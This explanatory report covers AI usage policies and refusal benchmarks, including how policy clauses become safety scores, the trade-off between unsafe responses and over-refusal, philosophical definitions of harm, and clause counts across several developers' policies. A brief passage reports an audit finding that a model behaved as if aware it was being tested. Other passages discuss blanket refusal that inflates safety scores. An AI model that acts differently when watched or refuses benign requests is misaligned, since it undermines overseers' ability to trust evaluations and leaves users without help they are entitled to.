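# Which kinds of harm AI usage policies and refusal datasets cover

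## Usage policies, refusal datasets and safety evaluations

Companies that offer large language models, which run chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, publish rules about what people may not do with them. Users may not ask for help with building a bomb, running a scam or stalking a former partner. Developers also train their models to refuse such requests, and they and outside researchers test the models with refusal datasets, which are sets of harmful prompts sorted by topic. Both the rules and the prompts reflect some view of what harm is. A person can suffer an injury, lasting distress, an affront, a false belief or the loss of a right, and a society can suffer damage that no single victim bears. Companies publish their policies and many researchers publish their datasets, so anyone can count which of these harms the rules and test prompts cover most, though it is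 harder to tell how well the tests measure each harm.

### The usage policy and its neighbours

A usage policy, which many developers call an acceptable use policy, sets binding rules on what users may do with a developer's models. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and found that some stand alone, some are part of the terms of service, and some are part of the copyright licence that comes with a downloadable model. In each case, the policy is binding because users accept it when they accept the terms or the licence. Acceptable use policies are older than AI chatbots. For example, some public libraries with 3D printers have policies against printing ghost guns.

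Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including a person typing into the Claude app, a business that builds a product on Claude, and that business's customers. Anthropic may warn a user it suspects of a violation, or slow, limit or end the user's access. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, a user who breaks the rules may lose access and can appeal. Anthropic may write different restrictions into contracts with government customers, and OpenAI grants exceptions to chosen partners case by case.

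Western law has largely left companies to decide the content of their acceptable use policies. When Klyman wrote, the EU's AI Act required providers of general-purpose models to disclose these policies but not to enforce them or to ban any particular use. Official guidance in China went further, listing 31 risks for developers to guard against.

A usage policy differs from a model behaviour policy, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out what the model itself should do or refuse. The two overlap only partly, for reasons given in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's usage policy bans spam and scams, but these offences depend on how someone uses a text after the model has written it. A genuine payment reminder and a fraudulent one can have identical wording, so the company looks for such abuse mainly at the level of the whole system. A model behaviour policy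 also covers matters for which no company would punish a user. Klyman observes that many developers train their models to be polite without forbidding users to ask for rudeness. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates a small set of hard rules, which no user can override, from a larger set of defaults, which users can. For example, a hard rule prohibits helping with a bomb, but a user can override the default against abuse by asking for a mocking "roast" of themselves.

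A developer publishes a model card alongside a model to list its intended and unsuitable uses. The card is not an enforceable contract, so calling a use "out-of-scope" is weaker than prohibiting it. The largest developers now also publish much longer system cards, which report tests run before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers seven areas, but only one, "safeguards and harmlessness", deals mainly with the everyday subjects of the usage policy.

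Much of the rest of that card concerns the developer's framework for catastrophic risks, which Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework. These frameworks apply to the developer rather than the user. They set thresholds of dangerous capability, and the company must strengthen its safeguards once a model crosses one. Anthropic judged, for instance, that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places that model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which required OpenAI to add protections even for use inside the company.

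### From a rule to a score

The rule against helping with self-harm shows how developers turn a policy prohibition into a test result, reported as a percentage in a system card. The rule starts as a clause, the lowest-level numbered or bulleted prohibition in a policy. Anthropic forbids users to "promote, facilitate, or glamorize suicide or self-harm", and gives the examples of asking for methods or for ways to hide the behaviour from others. OpenAI covers suicide, self-harm and disordered eating in a single line. Neither clause specifies what a model should write to a person in despair.

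The developer therefore has to decide which cases the clause covers. In the Model Spec, OpenAI extends the rule to indirect signs of danger and illustrates it with sample answers. In one sample, a user mentions having lost a job and being unable to pay the rent, then asks where to buy a rope. OpenAI treats an answer that suggests hardware stores as a violation and approves one that expresses concern and points to a crisis line. The boundaries between categories can also change. According to *Section 8*, a third-party summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic began testing disordered eating separately from suicide and self-harm when it announced the model in April 2026.

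The developer next writes or collects training prompts that fall inside the category and trains the model towards the answers the developer wants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people compare pairs of answers and the training process rewards the model for the kind they prefer. For self-harm, developers rarely want the model only to refuse. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help: the 988 hotline in the United States, Samaritans in Britain, and an online directory of helplines elsewhere. The model withholds information about methods but continues the conversation.

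A developer can also add a filter, a separate program that reads a model's prompts or answers and blocks some of them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are one underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and computer security, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. Filters make mistakes, so Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. A company can also adjust its filters after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives.

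Test prompts should differ from the training prompts, since otherwise a good score may show only that the model has memorized its training examples. OpenAI's older tests had become too easy, so for GPT-6 Astra it used conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use that existing models were not yet handling well. In some of the self-harm conversations, the danger is clear only from the whole exchange, not from any single message. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations do not represent those in ordinary traffic. It also runs the tests without the product's other safeguards, so the scores reflect the model alone rather than what a ChatGPT user would encounter. Such safeguards can change the results, as when Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own website and the site's standing safety instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

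A judge, either a person or another model, then decides whether each response breaks the rule. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from the developers' own behaviour rules, with each developer's own models as judges. It found compliance gaps of up to 20%. The standard was modest, since both the rules and the judges came from the developers, but a recorded failure may mean either that the model broke the rule or that the judge misread it.

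Finally, developers report a score. OpenAI publishes a "safe completion rate" and Anthropic a "harmless response rate", both of which rise as the model gets safer. According to *Section 8*, Mythos Preview gave harmless responses to 97.84% of violating single-message requests, 1.4 percentage points below the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Such comparisons need care, and OpenAI cautions readers against comparing scores across its system cards because policies, graders and datasets all change between them.

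### Two error rates

Developers use different names for their scores, and it is simpler to turn them all into rates of error. The unsafe-response rate concerns harmful prompts, and the over-refusal rate concerns harmless ones:

unsafe-response rate = (harmful prompts that get a rule-breaking response) ÷ (all harmful prompts)

over-refusal rate = (harmless prompts that the model declines) ÷ (all harmless prompts)

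The 97.84% for Mythos Preview thus corresponds to an unsafe-response rate of 2.16%. For example, a tester might try 200 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones on an ordinary model and two absurd models.

| Model | Unsafe responses (of 200) | Unsafe-response rate | Wrong refusals (of 300) | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 8 | 4% | 15 | 5% |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0% | 300 | 100% |
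| Complies with everything | 200 | 100% | 0 | 0% |

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect unsafe-response rate. The rate doesn't measure refusals of harmless requests, such as a refusal to tell someone the warning signs of suicide in a friend. Readers can therefore learn little from an unsafe-response rate published alone, since a developer can improve it by making the model refuse more often.

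The big developers now report both how often their models refuse benign requests and how often they respond harmlessly to harmful ones. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is a "Pareto improvement" over its predecessors, meaning that it does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely refused benign requests, but that its rate of harmless responses to single harmful messages was slightly lower than Claude Opus 5's, mainly on requests about illegal substances.

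OpenAI's examples of violations include a reply that expresses discomfort to a suicidal user and changes the subject. On many of the self-harm prompts, a judge who applied that rule in full would fail the model that refuses everything. That model gets a perfect score only if the judge looks for dangerous content and ignores whether the answer helps.

### Three tests of an evaluation

A low error rate is only as good as the evaluation that produced it, and three tests apply to every kind of harm.

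Coverage means having enough relevant items in the evaluation. If a dataset has only 20 prompts about eating disorders and a model handles all 20 safely, the model's true failure rate on such prompts could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Agreement measures whether judges reach the same verdict on the same response. If a user asks about rope and the response names a hardware store, one judge may think it missed a cry for help, while another may think it properly answered an ordinary question. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty in its account of suicide-related conversations, where users' intentions are often ambiguous and the right response is not always clear.

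Link to outcome means whether the score tracks harm in the world. A model might answer carefully in a self-harm test because it has recognised the test, but answer real people carelessly. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites some evidence for this worry from Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from that automated audit of the model's behaviour, a judge found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and had let this influence a choice. The audit was not a refusal test, and cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much, or in which direction, such awareness changes what the model does.

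### What it means for a kind of harm to dominate

Any claim that one kind of harm dominates must specify what is being counted. We count clauses in policies and prompts in refusal datasets. Klyman instead counted distinct categories of prohibited use and found 127 across the 30 policies. Anyone can check a clause count against the published text, but the number depends partly on drafting. OpenAI covers suicide, self-harm and disordered eating in one line, while Anthropic takes at least two clauses to cover the same harms, which doesn't mean that Anthropic cares twice as much about them. A count also applies only to the version of a policy in force on a given date, and OpenAI's changelog lists 14 revisions since February 2021.

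A kind of harm can dominate by having the most clauses, the most test prompts or the strictest enforcement, and a harm that ranks high on one measure may rank low on another. Biological weapons appear in just two clauses of Anthropic's policy, against six under the heading of deceptive campaigns, yet biology is one of the two fields in which the company has built strong filters and makes organisations apply for fuller access. The type of enforcement also varies. OpenAI's usage policy prohibits using its services to hurt oneself or others, but the company sends the conversations of users who plan to hurt others to human reviewers, who can ban accounts, and refers users who plan to hurt themselves to a helpline.

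## Six kinds of harm and how a rule is assigned to one

Counting clauses by kind of harm requires boundaries between the kinds and a rule for clauses that fit two. Philosophers of law have argued about what harm is since the nineteenth century, because they wanted to know which acts a state may punish, and most of their distinctions also work for usage policies. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has only 20 clauses, so a rule for assigning clauses can be tested on all of them.

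### Harm, wrong and offence

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power against a person only "to prevent harm to others". Under this principle, now known as the harm principle, the state may stop one person from beating or robbing another, but it may not stop people from smashing their own belongings, even to spare a neighbour the distaste of knowing about it. Mill never defined harm, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, he seems to have relied on his readers to know what the word meant.

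Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, gave the best-known definition of harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg explains that people have an interest in something when they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. Health and enough money to live on are "welfare interests", which people need whatever else they want. Writing a book or raising a family is an "ulterior interest", a long-term goal that someone values at least partly for its own sake. A strong wish is not enough to create an interest. Football fans who have no money on a match may badly want their team to win, but a defeat only spoils their mood. Feinberg concludes that people often feel disappointment and even frustration without suffering harm.

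The setback must also be wrongful. A tennis player who loses a final suffers a setback, and so does a shopkeeper whose rival sells something better, but nobody has wronged either of them. Cohen (2018), in *Harm*, quotes another of Feinberg's examples, a person so frail that a sneeze could knock them over. Such a person cannot demand that the government stop everyone else from sneezing. Critics reply that if a setback counts only when somebody acted wrongly, perhaps the wrong is what matters and the word "harm" adds little. Cohen accepts that the definition leaves hard cases open but considers this an advantage, because people must argue about right and wrong before they interfere with anyone.

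Joseph Raz instead defines harming people as diminishing their prospects. This definition fits losing a job better than brief pain, since someone can suffer agony for an hour and still have every option they had before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that anyone who argues from the harm principle needs to say which sense of harm they mean.

Offence is something less than harm. Feinberg thought the harm principle incomplete and added an offence principle, which allows the law to prevent serious offence to other people. In *Offense to Others* (1985), the second volume of his work on the limits of criminal law, he contrasts harm with states such as shock, disgust and revulsion, and uses the law of nuisance as a model for dealing with them. Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, explains that on this view offence can impair a person's liberty much as a nuisance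 does. Simpson grants this but doubts that it justifies regulation, because rules against offence can teach people to take offence more readily.

Mill and Raz would not let the state coerce anyone merely to prevent offence. Mill and Feinberg would not let it coerce competent adults for their own good either, though Raz and the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart sometimes would. A clause against self-harm would therefore fail Mill's test, and often Feinberg's, if it were a criminal law. But a company withdrawing a chatbot is much milder than a state sending people to prison. Cohen similarly argues that owners of private property may tell a visitor to stop talking even when the same speech would harm nobody elsewhere. The philosophy helps to tell clauses apart, but it doesn't settle which ones a company ought to have.

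### The six kinds and their borders

Usage policies use "harm" more loosely than Feinberg did. They forbid some things that merely offend and some lies that leave nobody worse off, so a scheme that covers these rules needs a broader definition than his.

| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical injury | Damage to a body, including death | Getting instructions for a bomb |
| Distress | Lasting or serious psychological suffering | Sending a stream of threats to a former partner |
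| Offence | Disgust, shock or affront that need not damage any further interest of the person offended | Making gory pictures to shock strangers |
| Deception | Causing someone to hold a false belief, whether or not loss follows | Passing off a chatbot's essay as a person's |
| Rights violation | Infringing a claim a person holds, such as privacy or equal treatment, even if no suffering follows | Secretly tracking someone's movements |
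| Societal harm | Damage to shared institutions or conditions that is not just the sum of injuries to identifiable victims | Flooding a public consultation with invented comments |

Distress is deeper and lasts longer than offence. Feinberg counts emotional stability among the welfare interests, so months of fear set back an interest, while disgust that fades by the evening does not. The difference is one of degree, so sensible people will sometimes draw the line in different places.

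Rights violations need their own category because someone can be wronged without obviously being harmed. Suppose a man enters your house while you are away, touches nothing, and leaves without you ever knowing. The legal theorists A.P. Simester and Andrew von Hirsch hold that he has violated your right but caused no harm. Cohen disagrees, because you have an interest in controlling who enters your home and the intruder has wrongfully set back that interest, whatever state he leaves the house in. Cohen adds that if a lack of after-effects made trespass harmless, it would also make rape harmless when the victim never learns of it, which Cohen finds unacceptable. Simester and von Hirsch accept that such a rape need not be a harm, though they think it should be a crime.

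Cohen claims more broadly that a harm is an event, not the condition it leaves someone in. On this view, a thief who takes a dollar a day from your bank account harms you even if Warren Buffett is secretly paying in $100 a day and you end up richer. The dispute matters for privacy clauses because people tracked in secret may never notice and may lose nothing they can point to. The tracker harms them on Cohen's account but only wrongs them on the rival one. A coder can leave that question open, because secret tracking infringes a claim either way and so counts as a rights violation.

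Societal harm is easiest to recognise when the individual losses are small. If someone persuades a few thousand voters that their polling stations have closed, each of them loses one vote, but everyone, including people who never believed the story, has to live with the result of a spoiled election. A terrorist attack also damages a society, but it does so by killing and wounding identifiable people, and those injuries come first.

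Deception fits awkwardly among the six kinds because it describes what someone does to another person's beliefs, while the other five describe damage or an affront that a victim or a society undergoes, or a claim that someone infringes. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, defines deception roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs, which doesn't require a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* separates what deception is from whether it is wrong, and people who plan a surprise party deceive the guest of honour without harming anyone. When deception does cause damage, the damage usually comes afterwards, when the victim sends the money or stops taking the medicine.

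Deception should be its own category in a count of what companies forbid, rather than each lie being filed under the harm it leads to, because the companies treat deception as a wrong in itself. Google has five clauses on deception, and four of them end with the words "in order to deceive". A user who claims that a person wrote a chatbot's text breaks one of these clauses even if every reader is content with the text.

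### The sorting rule

The coder assigns each clause one primary kind of harm, based on whether its own wording refers to a damaged body, a suffering person, an affront, a false belief, an infringed claim or a damaged institution. If a clause lists several acts, the coder chooses the kind that most of them share. If they share none, the coder goes by the heading above the clause.

The coder then records a secondary kind, which is the harm that most often follows from the forbidden act. For example, fraud is primarily deception and secondarily loss of property. Only primary kinds enter the totals, because otherwise a clause with a long chain of consequences would count several times.

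Clauses that name none of the six kinds of harm go into one of three residual categories. The first covers property and computer security. The second covers clauses that forbid something because it is illegal. The third covers clauses that protect the provider, such as a ban on bypassing the company's safety filters.

The rule is based on wording rather than consequences because anyone can check wording. To sort by consequences, a coder would have to guess what users do with the material, and would put a clause against false medical claims in different columns depending on whether they imagined someone dying or only losing some time.

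### Google's 20 clauses

Google last modified the policy on 17 December 2024, and that version was still online in August 2026. The policy groups its 20 clauses under four headings: dangerous or illegal activities; security; sexually explicit, violent, hateful or harmful activities; and misinformation. A closing paragraph allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. That paragraph is not counted because it prohibits nothing. In the table below, a dash means no single further harm stands out.

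| Clause | What it forbids | Primary kind | Secondary kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Content relating to child sexual abuse or exploitation | Rights violation | Distress |
| 1.2 | Facilitating violent extremism or terrorism | Physical injury | Societal harm |
| 1.3 | Facilitating non-consensual intimate imagery | Rights violation | Distress |
| 1.4 | Facilitating self-harm | Physical injury | Distress |
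| 1.5 | Facilitating illegal activities, such as making illegal substances | Residual: illegality | Physical injury |
| 1.6 | Violating others' rights, including privacy and intellectual property | Rights violation | Property |
| 1.7 | Tracking or monitoring people without consent | Rights violation | Distress |
| 1.8 | Unsupervised automated decisions that damage individual rights in areas such as jobs or housing | Rights violation | Property |
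| 2.1 | Spam, phishing or malware | Residual: security | Deception |
| 2.2 | Abusing or disrupting infrastructure or services | Residual: security | Societal harm |
| 2.3 | Getting round abuse protections or safety filters | Residual: provider | – |
| 3.1 | Hatred or hate speech | Offence | Rights violation |
| 3.2 | Harassment, bullying, intimidation, abuse or insults | Distress | – |
| 3.3 | Violence or inciting it | Physical injury | Distress |
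| 3.4 | Sexually explicit content | Offence | – |
| 4.1 | Frauds, scams or other deceptive actions | Deception | Property |
| 4.2 | Impersonating someone without disclosure | Deception | Rights violation |
| 4.3 | Misleading claims of expertise in areas such as health or law | Deception | Physical injury |
| 4.4 | Misleading claims about government, democratic processes or harmful health practices | Deception | Societal harm |
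| 4.5 | Claiming that only a human made generated content | Deception | – |

This method assigns five clauses each to deception and rights violations, three to physical injury, two to offence, one to distress and none to societal harm. The other four clauses go in a residual category.

Four of the five rights clauses are easy to code because they explicitly mention either rights or a lack of consent. Clause 1.8 also includes something like Feinberg's wrongfulness condition, because Google forbids automated decisions that hurt people's prospects only when no human supervises them.

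The fifth rights clause, on child sexual abuse, is harder to classify. A coder could reasonably put it under physical injury or distress, because abuse damages bodies and minds. The case for rights is that the clause covers any content that "relates to" abuse or exploitation. This includes passing on an old photograph, which violates the child's rights again without any new physical contact.

Clause 3.4 fits poorly under offence, because someone who asks for pornography in private offends nobody present. Mill would have said this was not the law's business. Legal moralists, who think the law may forbid acts simply because they are immoral, might still want to ban it, and a company may have commercial reasons to do so. None of the six kinds covers either motive, so the clause goes under offence as the nearest match.

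### How far the totals move

Four of the assignments are open to serious dispute.

Hate speech is under offence because Google's wording mentions only hatred, not discrimination or violence. But many people think hate speech denies its targets equal standing, in which case it violates their rights. Others would file it under distress or societal harm.

Self-harm is classed as physical injury because the term refers to an injury. A coder who thinks first of the despair behind the act would class it as distress.

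Phishing means tricking people into handing over passwords or money, so on its own it would count as deception. But clause 2.1 also covers spam and malware, and no single kind of harm fits all three, so the clause is assigned by its heading, which is on security.

Clause 4.4 covers false claims about elections, government and health. It applies only to claims intended to deceive, so it counts as deception, although a lie about an election is worse than most lies because it damages the election.

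The next table moves these clauses one at a time and then all together.

| Kind | Starting count | Hate speech to rights | Self-harm to distress | Phishing clause to deception | Election clause to societal | All four moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Rights violation | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Physical injury | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Offence | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
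| Distress | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Societal harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Residual | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

If hate speech can be assigned to any of four kinds of harm and the other three clauses to either of two, there are 32 possible codings. Deception and rights violations are the top two of the six kinds in all of them. Their order is much less certain, with rights violations leading alone in 12 codings, deception leading alone in 6, and the two tying in 14. If the clause on child sexual abuse is also reassigned, physical injury or distress can tie with them but never overtake them.

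Deception and rights violations clearly fill more of Google's list than any other kind of harm, but the small totals are less reliable. Reassigning one clause doubles the count for distress, and societal harm goes from absent to present. Before using a difference of one to claim that a policy neglects distress, a reader should check what its clauses cover.

The choice of rule matters more than any of these disputes. Suppose a coder changed only how the five deception clauses were filed, assigning each by the harm that follows. Fraud would go to property, impersonation to rights, false expertise to physical injury and false claims about elections to societal harm. Only the clause about claiming human authorship would still count as deception, and rights violations would be the single largest category, with six clauses. A claim that deception dominates a policy may therefore depend on whether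 the coder classified clauses by wording or by consequences.

### Other ways to sort harm

Researchers have proposed many taxonomies of AI harm, mostly to sort risks or incidents rather than rules. One of the most cited, by Weidinger and colleagues in 2022, divides the risks from language models into six areas: discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards, such as leaks of private data; misinformation; malicious uses; harms from human-computer interaction; and environmental and socioeconomic harms. Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, found that general taxonomies roughly share these six clusters plus a seventh, harm to human systems and institutions. The clusters mix kinds of damage with ways of causing it. For example, "malicious uses" covers both bombs and scams, and most of a usage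 policy would fall under it.

Shelby and colleagues surveyed 172 papers for their 2023 taxonomy and identified five types of harm: representational harms, such as demeaning stereotypes; allocative harms, such as unfairly refused loans; worse service for some groups; harms between people; and harms to society. This taxonomy divides discrimination much more finely than a single category for rights. Only one clause in Google's policy, on automated decisions, clearly deals with unfair allocation.

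*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) is the taxonomy most similar to the six-way sort. It draws on a public repository of more than 1,500 incidents and issues, and has nine harm types: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. None of the nine is for deception or offence. Impersonation comes under autonomy and defamation under reputation, so lies are classified by what the victim loses. Under the same rule, Google's deception column would have been empty.

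Abercrombie and colleagues also let annotators assign as many harms to an incident as they can find, which spares them some hard choices. For instance, their scheme lists suicide under physical harm and self-harm under psychological harm. This approach makes sense for a database of incidents, since one event can injure several people in several ways. But it makes it harder to tell which kind of harm is most common, because the totals depend partly on how thorough the annotators were. The group tested its definitions with more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents and revised the ones that caused disagreement. The coding above was done by a single reader and has not been tested in this way.

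Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, wanted mutually exclusive categories. They list 66 types of harm in 11 categories, but they put fraud under "Economic and Corporate Harm" when it hurts a business and under "Financial or Occupational Harm" when it hurts a person. That works for an incident with a known victim, but Google's clause against frauds and scams doesn't specify a victim, so it would fit both categories.

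In *LLM Harms*, Chen, Atkinson and colleagues (2025) sort harms mainly by where they arise: before deployment, in a model's direct output, through misuse, across society, or in later applications such as education. The first group includes the carbon footprint of training and the low pay of data labelers. A usage policy could hardly address these harms, since users' prompts don't cause them.

Anthropic's 2025 list of harm dimensions is shorter than most. It covers physical, psychological, economic and societal effects, and effects on individual autonomy. Like the nine-type scheme, it has no dimension for deception or offence.

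Keeping deception and offence separate lets a reader see how much of a policy concerns lies as such, and tell rules that protect people from injury apart from rules that mainly protect them from disgust. The disadvantage is that financial loss has no category of its own, as it does in the nine-type scheme and Anthropic's list. Here it appears only as the secondary kind of harm in a fraud clause or in a residual category. The classification also ignores severity, so Google's clause against terrorism counts the same as its clause against claiming that a person wrote a chatbot's essay.

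## What the published policies prohibit, counted by kind

The same sorting rule works on longer policies than Google's. Anthropic's policy has 88 clauses under 15 headings in the version in force in November 2026, and OpenAI's has 35 clauses in the version that took effect on November 20. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, now issues its rules under the name SpaceXSI. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since August 14, has 32 clauses. Rights violations are the largest of the six kinds in all three policies. In Google's, they tied with deception for the largest.

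| Primary kind | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights violation | 21 | 13 | 9 |
| Deception | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| Physical injury | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Distress | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Offence | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Societal harm | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Residual: property and security | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Residual: illegality | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Residual: provider | 8 | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 88 | 35 | 32 |

### Where the clauses went

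Anthropic's headings do much of the sorting, and only six of the 15 contain clauses of more than one kind.

| Anthropic's heading (shortened) | Clauses | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 4 | Illegality 3, rights 1 |
| Critical infrastructure | 3 | Societal harm 2, security 1 |
| Computer and network systems | 8 | Security 8 |
| Weapons | 6 | Physical injury 6 |
| Violence and hateful behaviour | 4 | Physical injury 3, rights 1 |
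| Privacy and identity | 3 | Rights 3 |
| Children's safety | 6 | Rights 6 |
| Cruel, abusive or psychologically harmful conduct | 9 | Distress 6, physical injury 1, rights 1, offence 1 |
| Disinformation | 4 | Deception 4 |
| Deceptive campaigns | 6 | Deception 6 |
| Democratic processes | 5 | Deception 3, societal harm 2 |
| Surveillance, censorship and law enforcement | 9 | Rights 9 |
| Fraudulent, abusive or predatory practices | 9 | Deception 7, security 2 |
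| Platform abuse | 8 | Provider 8 |
| Sexually explicit content | 4 | Offence 4 |

One of the six distress clauses, Anthropic's ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", has no human victim. It counts as distress because of its heading, whether or not a model can suffer.

Of OpenAI's 13 rights clauses, six cover privacy, five cover the sexual exploitation of minors, one covers sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content, and one covers automating high-stakes decisions without human review. The last clause lists 12 example areas, from housing to migration. Counting each area separately would raise OpenAI's total from 35 clauses to 46, and its rights clauses from 13 to 24. Anthropic has a similar requirement for human review in 11 areas, but words it as a condition on permitted uses, so it is not counted among Anthropic's 88 clauses.

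SpaceXSI's policy has only 30 different rules, because the bans on "critically harming" human life and on taking unauthorised actions on behalf of others each appear twice. None of the rules mentions bullying or harassment, though one forbids stalking and doxing (publishing someone's private details).

### How firm the ranking is

Rights violations lead partly because all the clauses on the sexual exploitation or abuse of children were coded as rights violations, for the same reason as Google's clause. If they were coded as physical injury instead, physical injury would lead OpenAI's list by 10 to 8. At Anthropic, deception would come first with 20, followed by physical injury with 16 and rights with 15. Rights would still lead at SpaceXSI, which has only one clause on child sexual exploitation or abuse.

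Anthropic's total of 20 clauses on deception also depends on how they are classified. Nine of them forbid deceptive campaigns or lies in politics, and someone more concerned with damage to public debate would count those as societal harm. That would leave 11 for deception and raise societal harm from 4 to 13.

OpenAI's total for deception is only two because one clause bans "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" together, which covers much of what Anthropic spreads over three headings. The other clause covers academic dishonesty. Offence is the only kind that stays at or near the bottom of all three lists under all of these changes.

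### What other researchers counted

For each of the 127 categories of use, Klyman recorded which of the 30 developers explicitly banned it in 2024. Counting the developers that ban a use gives quite different results from counting the clauses about it. Misinformation and harassment were the most widely banned, each by 26 developers. Privacy violations, discrimination and child sexual abuse material followed with 21 each. Only nine developers banned political content such as campaigning, seven banned weapons and four banned content promoting eating disorders.

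Harassment ties for first in Klyman's count, while distress, the kind of harm that includes it, gets only 6 of Anthropic's 88 clauses. Nearly every policy bans harassment, but doing so takes few words. By contrast, few policies covered weapons in 2024, and Anthropic now devotes six clauses to them.

Some of the gaps Klyman found have since closed. Klyman found that four developers had an eating-disorder rule: Character.AI, Cohere, Meta and Mistral. Anthropic and OpenAI now have one too. xAI was on a list of developers that had released a model with no usage policy, because anyone could download its Grok-1 under a standard open-source licence.

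Klyman also compared policies by the share of the 127 categories on which two developers agreed, meaning that both banned the use or neither mentioned it. BigCode, BigScience and Databricks agreed on more than 90%. Anthropic agreed with Meta, Mistral and several others on less than 60%. Developers that ban very few uses tend to score high with one another on this measure because neither mentions most of the categories.

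Meta's and Mistral's policies were among the more detailed in 2024, with 44 and 38 prohibited categories. Meta's rules on physical danger were unusually broad and barred people from using its downloadable Llama 2 model to operate critical infrastructure, transport technology or heavy machinery. Klyman points out that a robotics company using the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands might have broken the rule. But both companies were more permissive than many others on sexual content, banning only material related to prostitution or sexual violence.

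A second large count shows what a choice of unit can do. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) drew a list of 314 risks from 16 company policies and eight government ones. Its four top-level groups are very uneven:

| Group | Risks listed | Without the multiplied items |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and rights-related | 145 | 13 |
| Content safety | 79 | 79 |
| Societal | 52 | 52 |
| System and operational | 38 | 38 |
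| Total | 314 | 182 |

Legal and rights-related risks make up 46% of the list, but 132 of these 145 risks come from multiplying categories. The researchers combined each kind of privacy violation with each type of sensitive data, which gave 72 risks, and each kind of discrimination with each of 20 protected characteristics, which gave 60. For example, using health data without permission and using location data without permission count as two risks. Without the multiplied items, the group shrinks to 7% of the list and content safety becomes the largest group. The multiplication is useful for writing test prompts, since a model may refuse to insult one group and not another, but the resulting counts are very weak evidence of what companies care about.

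The same study also compared policies by theme, a comparison that the multiplication affects much less. Every company's policy covered privacy, harassment and other criminal activity. Only one of the 13 sets of policies, from the image-model developer Stability AI, dealt specifically with non-consensual nudity. All four of the late-2026 policies counted here mention it.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison, checked five providers' terms, collected in November 2025, against 15 categories. Anthropic had rules in all 15, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in 8 and xAI in 7. Anthropic's full score partly reflects how the categories were chosen. The researchers began with Anthropic's terms and took the categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's headings, which put providers that arranged their rules differently at a disadvantage.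 They also did not count Google as having a privacy rule, although Google forbids violating other people's privacy rights.

### China's list of 31 risks

Chinese developers work from a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which lists 31 risks in the text and images that AI services produce. The standard, in force since November 2025, applies to the companies that provide the services and not to their users, so it isn't a usage policy, but it shows what those companies have to prevent.

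The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations, seven violate the rights and interests of others, and two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. Under the sorting rule, rights violations are again the largest kind, with at least 16 of the 31 risks: the nine on discrimination, six of the seven on other people's rights, and one on intellectual property.

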